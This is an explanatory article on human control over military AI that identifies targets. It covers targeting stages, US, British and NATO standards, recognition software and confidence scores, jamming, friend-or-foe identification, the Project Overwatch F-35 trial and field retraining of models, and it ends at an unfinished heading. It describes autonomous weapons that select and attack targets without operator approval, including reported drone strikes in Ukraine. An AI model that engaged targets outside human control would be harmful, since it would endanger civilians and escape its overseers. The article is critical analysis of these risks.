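# Human control over adaptive military AI in target identification

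## How targets are identified and where people decide

Target identification is the part of a military attack in which a person or machine decides what a detected object is and whether it is a lawful and intended target. For most of the history of war, people did this by eye. Software now does a growing share of the work. It picks out objects in camera and radar data, labels them, ranks them for a commander and, in some weapons, goes straight on to attack them. The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. Since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the United States has taken part in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties.

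The debate has intensified because commanders can now send some weapons to find a type of target rather than a specific one, and because the recognition models inside weapons may change after deployment. Some people hold that existing law lets commanders delegate identification within limits. Others want a human to decide on every target, and still others want to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

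### From detection to assessment

Suppose a drone is circling over a road behind the front line, and its infrared camera picks up something warm moving beside the trees. So far this is only a *detection*, meaning that an object stands out from the background. People have already shaped the result by choosing where the drone would look, for how long and with which sensor.

The next step is *classification*, in which target recognition software sorts the objects in sensor data into types. It compares the shape with the examples in its training data and returns a label, such as "truck", usually with a score. *Identification* means determining whose truck it is, whether the law allows an attack on it, and whether the commander wants to attack it. *Selection* is the choice of which target to attack. If there are four enemy trucks and one munition, a person or a machine must pick one. *Authorisation*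 is the permission to attack. A person may give it for this particular truck. With an autonomous weapon (one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks), the only permission is the one given to launch the weapon.

*Engagement* runs from release to impact, and for part of that time an operator with a working link may be able to call off the weapon. *Assessment* follows, to determine whether the weapon hit the truck and who else was there. The findings affect the decision whether to strike again, and if a recognition model keeps learning in the field, they may also become training data for it.

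Armed forces divide the targeting sequence differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, uses the common six-step version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Identification has no step of its own and happens somewhere between the first and the fourth. This is one reason people who agree that "a human decides" can have quite different moments in mind.

A person can approve each target before the weapon fires, hold a veto over a weapon that will otherwise fire, or set limits beforehand (such as the area, hours and kind of vehicle) and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. The Congressional Research Service matches these arrangements to the usual terms: a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The last label is slightly misleading, because whoever sets the limits has made real choices. Under American policy those limits are binding,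 so a system that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or go back to an operator.

The human in the loop is often several people. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage based on what the others have seen.

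Authorisation can also rest on the work of people whom the commander has never met. The Cove describes a hypothetical officer who receives a strike recommendation at 02:47. The model belongs to an allied force, whose analysts have spent sixteen hours building the picture of the target. The software gives a confidence of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, thirty of which go to the legal adviser. The scenario is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how authorisation can be entirely a human decision even when nearly all of the identification took place elsewhere, some of it in software that the officer cannot audit.

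Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that American forces in the 2026 campaign against Iran had used AI to direct over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 different targets in four days. That is an average of about one target every three minutes. Because many teams work in parallel, the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target or what they checked. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, which reports the declaration, also quotes the retired general David Deptula, who sees the important distinction as being between AI that supports the sequence of attack and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear enough in extreme cases, but much less so when a person quickly approves whatever the software ranks first.

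### Why "truck" is not yet a target

If a district has a hundred trucks of the same model, with ten driven by enemy soldiers and ninety by farmers and hauliers, a classifier that never errs will correctly identify the model of all hundred. A weapon that attacked based on that label alone would hit a truck driven by a civilian nine times out of ten.

The label does not show a vehicle's allegiance, use or context. Allegiance is hard to determine because opposing armies often drive the same vehicles and capture them from each other. Use affects whether a vehicle is a lawful target. A civilian truck loaded with artillery shells may be one, whereas a military ambulance doing its work is not. Context can change within minutes, for example if the crew surrenders or the truck stops beside a clinic. A judgement that a truck belongs to the enemy and may lawfully be attacked therefore applies to a particular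 moment, and it can stop being correct between target selection and impact.

The legal part of that judgement comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

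The duty of distinction applies mostly during identification. Proportionality is usually judged at authorisation, because it requires a view of the whole situation, including the purpose of the attack. Precaution applies throughout, so the ability to abort matters even after a careful approval.

A confidence score of 0.94 for "truck" measures how well an image fits that category, but does not by itself establish that the truck is a lawful target. How far anyone should trust the score depends on whether the conditions resemble those of the training data. A system that produces the label "enemy truck" can be no more reliable than the criteria its developers used for "enemy" when they labelled their examples. The Cove usefully proposes that, before a strike, a legal adviser first ask whether the commander could distinguish the target as lawful on evidence held independently of the AI. If not,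 the commander is approving the machine's identification rather than making one.

Official terms blur the same point. The governing US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which makes identification part of selection. Yet under the same glossary, a weapon that does the work of "identifying potential targets" itself still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps the decision to select. An assurance that the machine identifies and the human selects could therefore mean that the software only labels an object as a truck, or that it also determines whose truck it is.

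### Autonomy, adaptivity and loose tasking

Public debate tends to confuse autonomy, adaptivity and loose tasking. An autonomous weapon acts without intervention. In an adaptive system, people or the system itself change the model after fielding, using data from operations, whereas a static system keeps the model that officials approved until people replace it. Loose tasking is a property of the order, in which a commander names a kind of target, an area and a time, and leaves the choice of individual targets to the system.

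A landmine has the first property but neither of the others. Once armed, it goes off without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that mines therefore count as autonomous weapons under the definition most states and scholars use. (The Pentagon keeps them out of Directive 3000.09 by a separate exclusion.) A mine does not learn, and it does not choose among targets, since whatever presses on it sets it off, friend or enemy. It is fair to object that a mine does not "identify" anything. It is a limiting case, in which the entire target profile is a certain weight on a plate. A target profile describes what the weapon may attack in terms a sensor can detect.

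A loitering weapon is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. A commander might order a static one, whose AI model is fixed and does not adapt, to look for one type of truck in one valley for the next two hours. If the weapon finds a truck, sends back an image and waits for an operator to approve the strike, it is loosely tasked but not autonomous. If it strikes without waiting for approval, it is both loosely tasked and autonomous.

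The US Department of Defense defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank or aircraft does not. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class and attacks them without an operator's approval is therefore autonomous, however narrow the class. A system that shows an operator an image of a truck and attacks only if the operator approves is harder to classify. On paper, the operator selects the truck by approving it. Whether that is a selection in any fuller sense depends on what operators can see besides the image and how often they reject a target.

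A system can also be adaptive without being an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system, for example, proposes or ranks targets for people who decide whether to attack. If its developers retrain it every week on corrections from the analysts who use it, the target list that a commander reads on Monday may come from a different model than the previous Friday's list.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two apparent cases of autonomous attack from the war in Ukraine in 2026. A Ukrainian drone developer claimed that ten drones, cut off from their communications link, had used onboard AI to identify and attack Russian soldiers. In Zaporizhzhia, a Russian drone killed three civilians, and Ukrainian air defence commanders inferred from the wreckage that it had guided itself, since it held a processor and cameras but apparently no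 antenna for contact with an operator. Neither case involved a model that changed in response to battlefield data, as the article stresses.

Treating the properties separately also prevents definitions from settling the argument in advance. Lundgren and Wood object to any definition of autonomy that includes learning in the field. They argue that nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites itself in real time, so the definition alone would make every autonomous weapon look unacceptable. They find the opposite fault in an older British definition. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", a requirement so demanding that Britain could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened the wording.

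CSIS raises a different question, about the boundary between a weapon and the software behind it. The American definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If targeting software assigned targets and launched drones at them without an operator's involvement, it would select and engage targets as the directive describes, even though it runs on a server. CSIS wants the Pentagon to say so in the definition. This seems to be a correct reading of the existing wording, but it has the awkward consequence that a decision-support system can become part of an autonomous weapon, with no change to its code, when a commander stops requiring approval.

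### What the official standards ask of people

States have put the human role into a handful of short phrases. The Cove compares those that matter most to Australia's partners:

| Source of the standard | Wording | Text |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09, January 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 |
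| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply" | Principles of Responsible Use of AI in Defence, 2021, revised July 2024 |
| 42 states at the CCW talks | "meaningful human control" | Joint statement, September 2025 |

The American phrase is a design rule: weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. The government has deliberately left "appropriate" loosely defined. A 2018 US white paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. "Judgment" covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends a loitering weapon to attack one model of truck in one valley could therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the trucks.

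The directive's standard is loose, but it does require senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. This senior review is in addition to testing rules and the ordinary legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are certain defensive systems that shoot at incoming objects under an operator's supervision and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though a law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

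Pentagon spokespeople sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official says that, under the directive, autonomous capabilities have always had a human operator in the loop. The directive does not require this. It defines weapons that act without further operator input and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have been describing practice, which could well be more cautious than the policy but is easier to change.

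The British wording uses "oversight" where the American wording uses "judgement". Taken literally, oversight could mean watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong, so it could include a power to veto as well as a power to decide. The wider British policy uses the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", but describes this as the result of "context-appropriate human involvement", so the control required still depends on what is appropriate. NATO's wording requires a human to be responsible for the outcome but does not specify at which step, if any, that person must look at the target.

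"Meaningful human control" on its face requires more, since control suggests power over what the weapon does as well as a considered decision to release it. The phrase has no agreed definition, however. Some supporters mean a human decision on each target, while others would accept tight advance limits on target type, area and duration. In the example of the truck in the valley, the first group would call a weapon that attacks without further human approval unlawful or at least unacceptable. The second group's judgment would depend on the size of the valley and who else drives through it. Australia did not join the 42 states. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas siblings that rest on the same IHL and differ mainly in procedure, training and audit. That seems fair for a strike that a person approves on sight of the target, but none of the three formulas gives a definite answer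 for a loosely tasked weapon that attacks by itself.

### What changed in 2026

The American standard is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline; Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated November 2026, still quote the 2023 text as the American definition. The memorandum contains no new formula for human judgement, but it defines "controllability", one of the qualities it requires of military AI, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person with a veto, or even one who reviews strikes afterwards and adjusts the system, could meet that definition.

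In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its joint targeting publication, the manual for how American forces choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". The manual also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and compliance with the law of war. The new chapter is a forecast and gives no new permission, but it is the clearest official statement that the Pentagon expects the human role to move from making decisions towards vetoing them. A Pentagon official responded to the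 report by repeating that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Analysts disagree about how much the directive should change. CSIS wants a wider definition that reaches targeting software, whereas Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for an update. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

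The wording has changed less elsewhere. The Cove's 2026 comparison cites the 2024 versions of the British and NATO texts. The CCW expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that largely follows the American one. Australia published a defence AI policy in March 2026 that commits its forces to lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls, but it does not specify what a commander must do with a machine's recommendation. Until it does, according to The Cove, Australian officers who deploy with allies work in practice to whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool.

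## Advances in sensing, communications and friend-or-foe identification

Human control depends more on an aircraft's software and radios than on its range, speed or warhead. Recognition software determines which judgements a machine can make without a person. The communications link determines whether a person can correct those judgements in time, and friend-or-foe equipment supplies part of the evidence about whose side an object is on. None of these functions is limited to one kind of aircraft or vehicle.

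With the US Army's "aided" target recognition software, a person decides whether to act on the output, whereas an "automatic" recognition system acts on it without that decision. Army researchers worked on the software mainly for ground platforms before moving it to small drones, according to Lafontaine (2025) in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. The C5ISR Center is the Army's research centre for sensors and communications. The Army also wants aided recognition in a new infrared sensor for scouts, which soldiers can carry or mount on a vehicle (U.S. Army, *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*).

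A single aircraft's role can also change. Early in 2026 the Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone made by Perennial Autonomy, was used mainly for reconnaissance and one-way attack. By July, with a movable camera, more sensors and new software, it was ramming other drones in tests. A rule written for a type of aircraft would not have covered most of the important changes in that upgrade.

### How recognition software arrives at a label

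A computer receives an image from an infrared camera as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. Modern recognition software usually runs these numbers through a neural network, a long chain of calculations. Developers adjust the network using thousands of labelled images until its output matches the labels. Early steps respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later steps respond to combinations of them, such as a turret above a row of wheels.

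The software draws boxes on the image and gives each box a score for every class on a fixed list. One box might get 0.94 for "tank", 0.04 for "truck" and 0.02 for "other vehicle". If the highest score passes a threshold, the software reports a tank. A lower threshold catches more real tanks but also raises more false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold decides how to trade missed targets against mistaken ones, long before an operator looks at the screen.

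Software sorts radio signals in a similar way. A receiver measures features of a radar's transmissions, such as their frequency and timing, and software compares them with a library of known emitters. A trained model can help when a signal fits several entries or none exactly. Both methods match patterns. The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman points out in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that drone AI does not understand the situation as an operator would.

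### What a confidence score means

A score of 0.94 means a 94% chance that the object is a tank only if the score is *calibrated*, so that about 94 of every 100 objects with that score are tanks. Most people would read it as a 94% chance in either case. Developers can check calibration on test data, but the result depends on what the data contained.

Suppose that software labels 95 of every 100 tanks as tanks, but mislabels 5 of every 100 trucks as tanks. On a test range with equal numbers of each, 95% of its "tank" labels are right. On a road that carries 99 trucks for every tank, the same software produces about five false "tank" labels for each correct one, so only 16% of them are right.

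Unfamiliar objects cause a different error. In many models the scores must add up to one, so a combine harvester that matches nothing on the list may still receive a high score as a tank or a truck. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, notes that machine learning also lacks an underlying theory that would let testers use their results to predict performance in untested conditions. Scores that proved reliable in a dry summer are therefore weak evidence that the same model's scores will be reliable in snow.

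### How several sensors become one answer

Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sources. The software first aligns the measurements in time and place, then determines which ones come from the same object, and finally combines the evidence about that object's identity.

Suppose a vehicle is equally likely at the start to be a tank or a truck, and a tank is four times as likely as a truck to produce the camera image and five times as likely to produce the radar return. If the sensors err independently, the combined odds that it is a tank are 4 × 5, or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. But if a single cause can mislead both sensors, such as a piece of farm machinery with roughly a tank's outline and bulk, the radar adds little and the real odds stay nearer 4 to 1. Software that multiplies anyway will overstate the odds. Software can also give a wrong answer when every sensor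 has worked properly, by attaching a radio signal from one vehicle to the picture of the vehicle next to it.

Sensor fusion affects human control because a commander usually sees one symbol on a map, which hides any disagreement between the sensors. The same is true at higher levels of command. *AI on the Frontline* (Blanco, 2026) describes a V Corps exercise in March 2026 in which AI in an operations centre analysed data from numerous sources and recommended targets for artillery. A person reviewing such a recommendation can contribute more if the system displays the separate pieces of evidence rather than only the recommendation.

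### What the Army has tested and what it has published

The Army's 4th Infantry Division began with an easy case. In November 2025, at an exercise in Colorado called Ivy Sting 2, a drone streamed video of an artillery range to software that picked out a tank as a target for the guns. People still looked at the target before anyone fired. Soldiers had spent the previous week training the models on the old vehicles the division uses as targets, its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, explained in Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). In the briefing transcript, the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a reporter asked how much faster the software made the process and how well it identified targets. Ellis replied that it was faster but gave no measurement, and added that the trial had used one target in a roughly known place.

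Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the programme, argued at the same briefing that even false detections save time, because soldiers can reject them quickly instead of searching everywhere. They probably do save time, but soldiers who look where the software points may not look elsewhere. If the software misses an ambulance a few hundred metres from the tank, soldiers may not see it, whereas they can at least check a false alarm.

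The tests in 2026 were larger. In May the division used aided recognition in Ivy Mass, an exercise in which two brigades used the new command network while a red team attacked it with electronic and cyber means. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) contains no detection or error rates. ExecutiveGov reports that the C5ISR Center has also tested its software with an operational unit and used soldiers' feedback to adapt it for drone missions. The Army trains the software on images from varied environments so that it can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. It plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and is pairing the software with a program that coordinates groups of drones. The ExecutiveGov report also contains no accuracy figures.

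The most informative evidence comes from the Bumblebee, because outsiders watched it being tested. In July 2026 soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tested its second version at Fort Benning, Georgia. The Army's own account, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (Scher, 2026), describes a drone that tracks and rams its targets autonomously "with operator oversight". A reporter for the defence publisher Janes saw a less finished system, whose automatic recognition was still not always accurate (*Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts*, 2026). During one low intercept the drone locked onto its target and then lost it. An operator explained that the software has more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against a blue sky. In a handful of cases the Bumblebee flew past its target and hit it on a later attempt.

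Lieutenant Colonel Alex Morse, an acquisition official with the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told Janes that recognition had improved significantly over nine weeks of trials, but his colleague Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley said the technology was "definitely not there yet". Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* reports that operators and Army officials agreed it needed more work before production. The Bumblebee had already received a three-year, $500 million contract in May.

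The nearest thing to an accuracy figure is a goal reported in Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*. Soldiers at Dynamic Front, an exercise in Europe, tried a system that sorts intelligence data, and officials want its assessments to agree with those of human analysts as much as 90% to 95% of the time. Colonel Jeff Pickler, one of the commanders, expects a European war to require processing upwards of 1,500 targets a day. At 1,500 targets, meeting the goal would still leave 75 to 150 disagreements a day for somebody to resolve. Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because analysts and software can make the same mistake, especially if the analysts have already seen the software's answer.

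The Army has shown that the software can find some targets and run in a large exercise. Outsiders still cannot tell how many real targets it misses, how often it raises false alarms, or what it does with civilian vehicles.

### When the link to the operator fails

A remotely piloted drone needs at least two radio links, one to carry commands to the drone and one to send video back. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies so that the receiver cannot separate the signal from the noise. Because radio signals weaken with distance, a modest jammer near the drone can drown out a stronger transmitter many kilometres away. If the enemy jams only the video, the operator can still send an order to abort but no longer knows whether to, while jamming the commands may leave the operator watching an attack without being able to stop it. Jammers also target satellite navigation, which uses a separate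 signal. Losing it can weaken human control because commanders often limit a drone to a certain area, and the drone needs a reliable position to stay inside it.

Some responses restore contact with people. A relay, such as a second drone flying higher or closer to the operator, receives the signal and sends it on, which shortens each hop and gets around hills. In a mesh network, every radio can pass on messages for the others, so traffic takes another route when one connection fails. Ellis calls the Army's aim "transport diversity", meaning several ways to move the same data. At Ivy Sting 2, a mesh network built by the defence company Anduril carried the drone's video to the recognition software, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025).

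The software at Ivy Sting 2 drew the video from a cloud server, so jamming that cut off the video would have stopped both the software and the human from identifying targets. At Ivy Mass, the division put computing hubs in vehicles, including Ellis's, to keep applications running when long-distance links failed. People near the front could then still use the software, although the same failure might separate them from analysts and legal advisers at headquarters.

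Onboard processing can remove the need for contact. Irina Terekh, the head of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company's systems can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication, though for now a human has to be involved. Another expert interviewed by UNN described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for the target by itself. The expert warned that an error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians.

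A weapon can also abort its mission when its communications link fails. Testers at Yuma check this in loitering weapons that the Army hopes to issue by 2028, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground tests Low Altitude Stalking and Striking Ordnance*. A weapon that loses its link must return to its designated location, and an armed one must stay inside a set boundary.

| Response to jamming | Who identifies the target | What the operator can do during the jamming |
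|---|---|---|
| Relay or mesh network | A person, if any route survives | Approve, redirect or abort |
| Return when the link fails | Nobody, because the attack stops | Wait for contact |
| Onboard tracking of a target the operator chose | A person, before the link failed | Nothing |
| Onboard search for a kind of target | The software | Nothing |

Onboard tracking can reduce human control more than it seems to, even though a person has already identified the target. If the target goes behind a building, the software may lose it, as the Bumblebee lost its target in flight, and then lock on again. If there are two similar trucks behind the building, locking on again is a new identification, made by the software rather than a person.

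Public descriptions often leave these arrangements hard to tell apart. EIN Presswire's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* includes an Army account of a 2026 experiment in which a munition launched from a crewed aircraft "independently identified" and destroyed a high-priority threat. That description could fit either a munition that confirmed a target the crew had picked or one that searched for a kind of target and chose one itself.

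Onboard recognition can also help keep people involved. A drone that finds a possible target could send one still image through a link too poor for video and wait for a yes or no. A compressed 50-kilobyte still uses 0.4 megabits, 300 times less than a minute of live video at two megabits per second. The drone's designers and commanders decide whether it waits, and cost may influence their decision. A source at the Fort Benning trial told Janes that the Bumblebee is relatively cheap partly because it lacks a high-end radio.

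### Coded identification and the meaning of silence

Neither a good image nor a working link establishes whose side an object is on. For aircraft, the standard tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded question and answer between two pieces of equipment. It works in five steps:

1. A radar detects an aircraft, and the operator directs an interrogator, a device that sends the question, towards it.
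2. The interrogator transmits a coded question.
3. If the aircraft carries a transponder with the right secret key, the transponder accepts the question as genuine and sends a coded reply.
4. The interrogator checks the reply and matches its direction and timing to the object on the radar.
5. If everything fits, the display marks the aircraft as a friend. If no valid reply arrives, the aircraft remains unknown.

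The current NATO version, Mode 5, encrypts the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily fake a reply. Transponders used to be too bulky for small drones. Sagetech Avionics' sponsored article *Certified Identify Friend or Foe Capability Expands the Use of Drones* announced a certified Mode 5 transponder about the size of a deck of cards in 2021. The company's chief executive points out that soldiers cannot rely on appearance, because many enemy drones can mimic friendly ones. Such transponders identify only the drones that carry them, and only to units with the equipment to query them, although the article calls the problem solved.

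A friendly drone may fail to reply to an interrogator because its transponder is broken, switched off or using an expired key, or because jamming drowns out the reply. Suppose that 100 friendly drones and five enemy drones are in the air, and that one in 20 friendly transponders fails to answer. Ten drones would then be silent, five of them friendly, and a rule to shoot at every silent drone would be wrong half the time. Many small drones carry no transponder, which makes this error rate worse. In the U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future*, Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Imbraico, who coaches units on aviation and airspace at a training centre in Germany, describes a battlespace saturated with enemy or unknown drones whose positions nobody knows.

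Civilians cannot answer a military IFF signal. An airliner's civil transponder transmits its identity and altitude, which is useful evidence but not proof, because civil signals are unencrypted and anyone with the equipment can imitate them. A farmer's truck or a person on foot carries no transponder. Armed forces could not solve this by giving civilians military transponders, because a secret key shared with millions of people would soon reach the enemy. IFF can therefore protect an army from its own weapons, but it does almost nothing to protect civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a weapon that treated anyone who did not reply as an enemy would reverse the legal presumption.

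### Identification from emissions, shape and behaviour

When an object does not answer an identification request, people and software have to infer its identity from its emissions, shape and behaviour. Radar emissions are the most useful clue at long range. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) explains that air combat now usually happens beyond visual range, so pilots depend on sensors to tell friend from foe. A camera or imaging radar can capture an object's shape, which can narrow it down to a model. Behaviour adds context. An aircraft that keeps to a civil air route at a steady height is probably an airliner. One that flies low and fast towards a base is more worrying, though it could be a damaged friendly aircraft returning.

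All three clues are better for identifying what something is than whose it is. For example, the signal from an air-defence missile system's radar can identify it as a Russian-made SA-20, but Greece, a NATO member, has long operated a version of the same system. The signal's origin in Russian territory is stronger evidence of allegiance than any feature of the signal.

Even the type of an air defence system can be hard to establish. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a case from F-35 patrols along NATO's eastern flank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Intelligence had reported an SA-20, and Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing flew F-35s there, was sure that it was one. The jet flagged the signal as unidentified, possibly because the radar was operating in a wartime mode that nobody had recorded before. Specialists then updated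 the signal library and loaded it back into the jet, and NATO aircraft could recognise the system. The people had identified it correctly because they had evidence from outside the aircraft.

### Project Overwatch

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, wants to use AI to shorten that cycle. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it had recently flown an F-35 with an AI model for combat identification, the sorting of detected objects into friendly, enemy, neutral or unknown (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The flight, from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, was part of a demonstration called Project Overwatch. The company says this was the first time a tactical AI model had generated an independent identification on a pilot's display in flight.

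The model worked on radio emitters whose identity was ambiguous. A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot received information from both the existing identification system and the new one, in the same style of display. This is sensible for human control, because a disagreement between the two would warn the pilot that the identification was uncertain, whereas a single fused answer could hide the uncertainty. The value of the warning depends on how independent the systems' answers are, since a faulty measurement could cause errors in both if they use the same antennas. The pilot also needs time to consider a disagreement, but Lockheed Martin's main argument for the technology is that pilots have no time to spare in combat.

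After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters and retrained the model to recognise the new class, which took minutes. They loaded the updated model for the next flight, all within one mission planning cycle. The system is adaptive as the term is used here, although people on the ground updated the model and it did not change during the flight.

"Within minutes" describes only the retraining. Trevithick notes that nobody outside the company knows how long the whole process took, from collecting the data to loading the model back into an aircraft. Lockheed Martin has not published how many emitters the model encountered, how often it identified them correctly, or which system was right when the two disagreed. The company reports that the AI reduced delays in the pilot's decisions, but gives no measurement.

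If the automated tool mislabels a new emitter, the update will train the model to repeat the mistake with confidence. Adding a class can also make a model worse at recognising the old ones, and Lockheed Martin mentions no check for this before the reload. Real adversaries' equipment would be harder still to identify, because they hide how it behaves. Semafor cites the resulting lack of good training data as one reason military AI can be unreliable.

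Lockheed Martin, which hopes to sell the technology, ran the Project Overwatch demonstration and describes integration into the F-35 as only a possibility. The demonstration is still good evidence that an AI model can run inside a fighter's identification system and that engineers can change it between flights. Developers of electronic warfare systems hope that an aircraft will eventually be able to analyse an unknown signal and update itself mid-mission, when no engineer could check the new label before the pilot saw it.

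## How identification models learn after deployment

A recognition model can lose accuracy soon after it reaches the field because conditions no longer match its training data, for example when the leaves fall, the enemy repaints its vehicles, or a new radar appears. Engineers call this distribution shift. The usual remedy is to update the fielded model with new data. Engineers can do this between missions, as Lockheed Martin's did in Project Overwatch. A field unit can also label its own images and retrain the model on a local computer, or several sites can merge what their separate copies have learned. In principle, a weapon could change its own model during a mission. Human control depends most on who can examine and reject the new model before it is used.

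### Retraining by engineers between missions

*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes a Ukrainian case from mid-2022. Reconnaissance units were using small drones with recognition software to find Russian forces. The Russians changed their camouflage and began using decoys, which confused the software. Ukrainian soldiers sent new images to volunteer technical teams, who retrained the model, and a patch reached the drones within days.

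West and colleagues, writing for the Australian Army's research centre, say such updates should ideally come within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation. They cite the precedent of electronic warfare aircraft, whose support staff already update libraries of enemy signals in or near the theatre of war. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) reports a CSIS finding that Ukraine trains small models on small datasets, which lets developers retrain the models quickly. The training images come from companies' battlefield operations or from social media.

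Engineers at a laboratory have the best chance of catching a bad update because they can keep the old model and its test data to compare with the new one. Whether they make that comparison depends on the organisation. West and colleagues warn that modifications arranged by individual units may escape quality checks and leave drones in the same force running different software.

Retraining against camouflage also carries a risk for civilians. Suppose the enemy covers its trucks with the same netting that local farmers use on theirs. Engineers add images of netted trucks to the training data under the label "enemy truck", and the updated model finds more of them. But the model may also have learned to treat netting as a sign of the enemy, and so mistake farmers' trucks for enemy ones. A test that contains only enemy vehicles would show the improvement, but engineers would detect the mistakes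 only if the test also included farmers' trucks.

### Retraining by a field unit

Sending video to distant engineers uses scarce bandwidth, and rules on classified material may forbid it. Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company founded by researchers from Uppsala University, sells software that can select images, label them and train on them using a single computer near the front, such as a laptop or a server in a command vehicle. The company's brochure, *Sovereign Edge AI Software*, reports trials in live exercises with real drone feeds.

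Andreas Hellander, the company's chief executive, explains the sequence in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. First, software picks out the images most likely to improve the model, such as uncertain detections and unfamiliar objects. Developers call this *active learning*, although the model has not changed yet. A person then labels the selected images, and the local computer retrains the model on them and tests it against a benchmark. Before an operator approves the new version, it can also run in *shadow mode*, where it produces labels alongside the current model but no one acts on its labels.

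Local retraining lets people who know the area label the data. A soldier who has watched a road for a month may know which trucks belong to the dairy, which a distant engineer could not tell from an image. But the soldier may not be trained to judge whether a model's test results are good enough, and may have to do so after a night on patrol.

TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that Hellander sees a lasting advantage in releasing several new versions of a model within a single day or operation, with retraining done on computers belonging to platoon or company headquarters. Five versions in a ten-hour day would leave only two hours per version for labelling, training, testing and approval.

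### Merging updates from several sites

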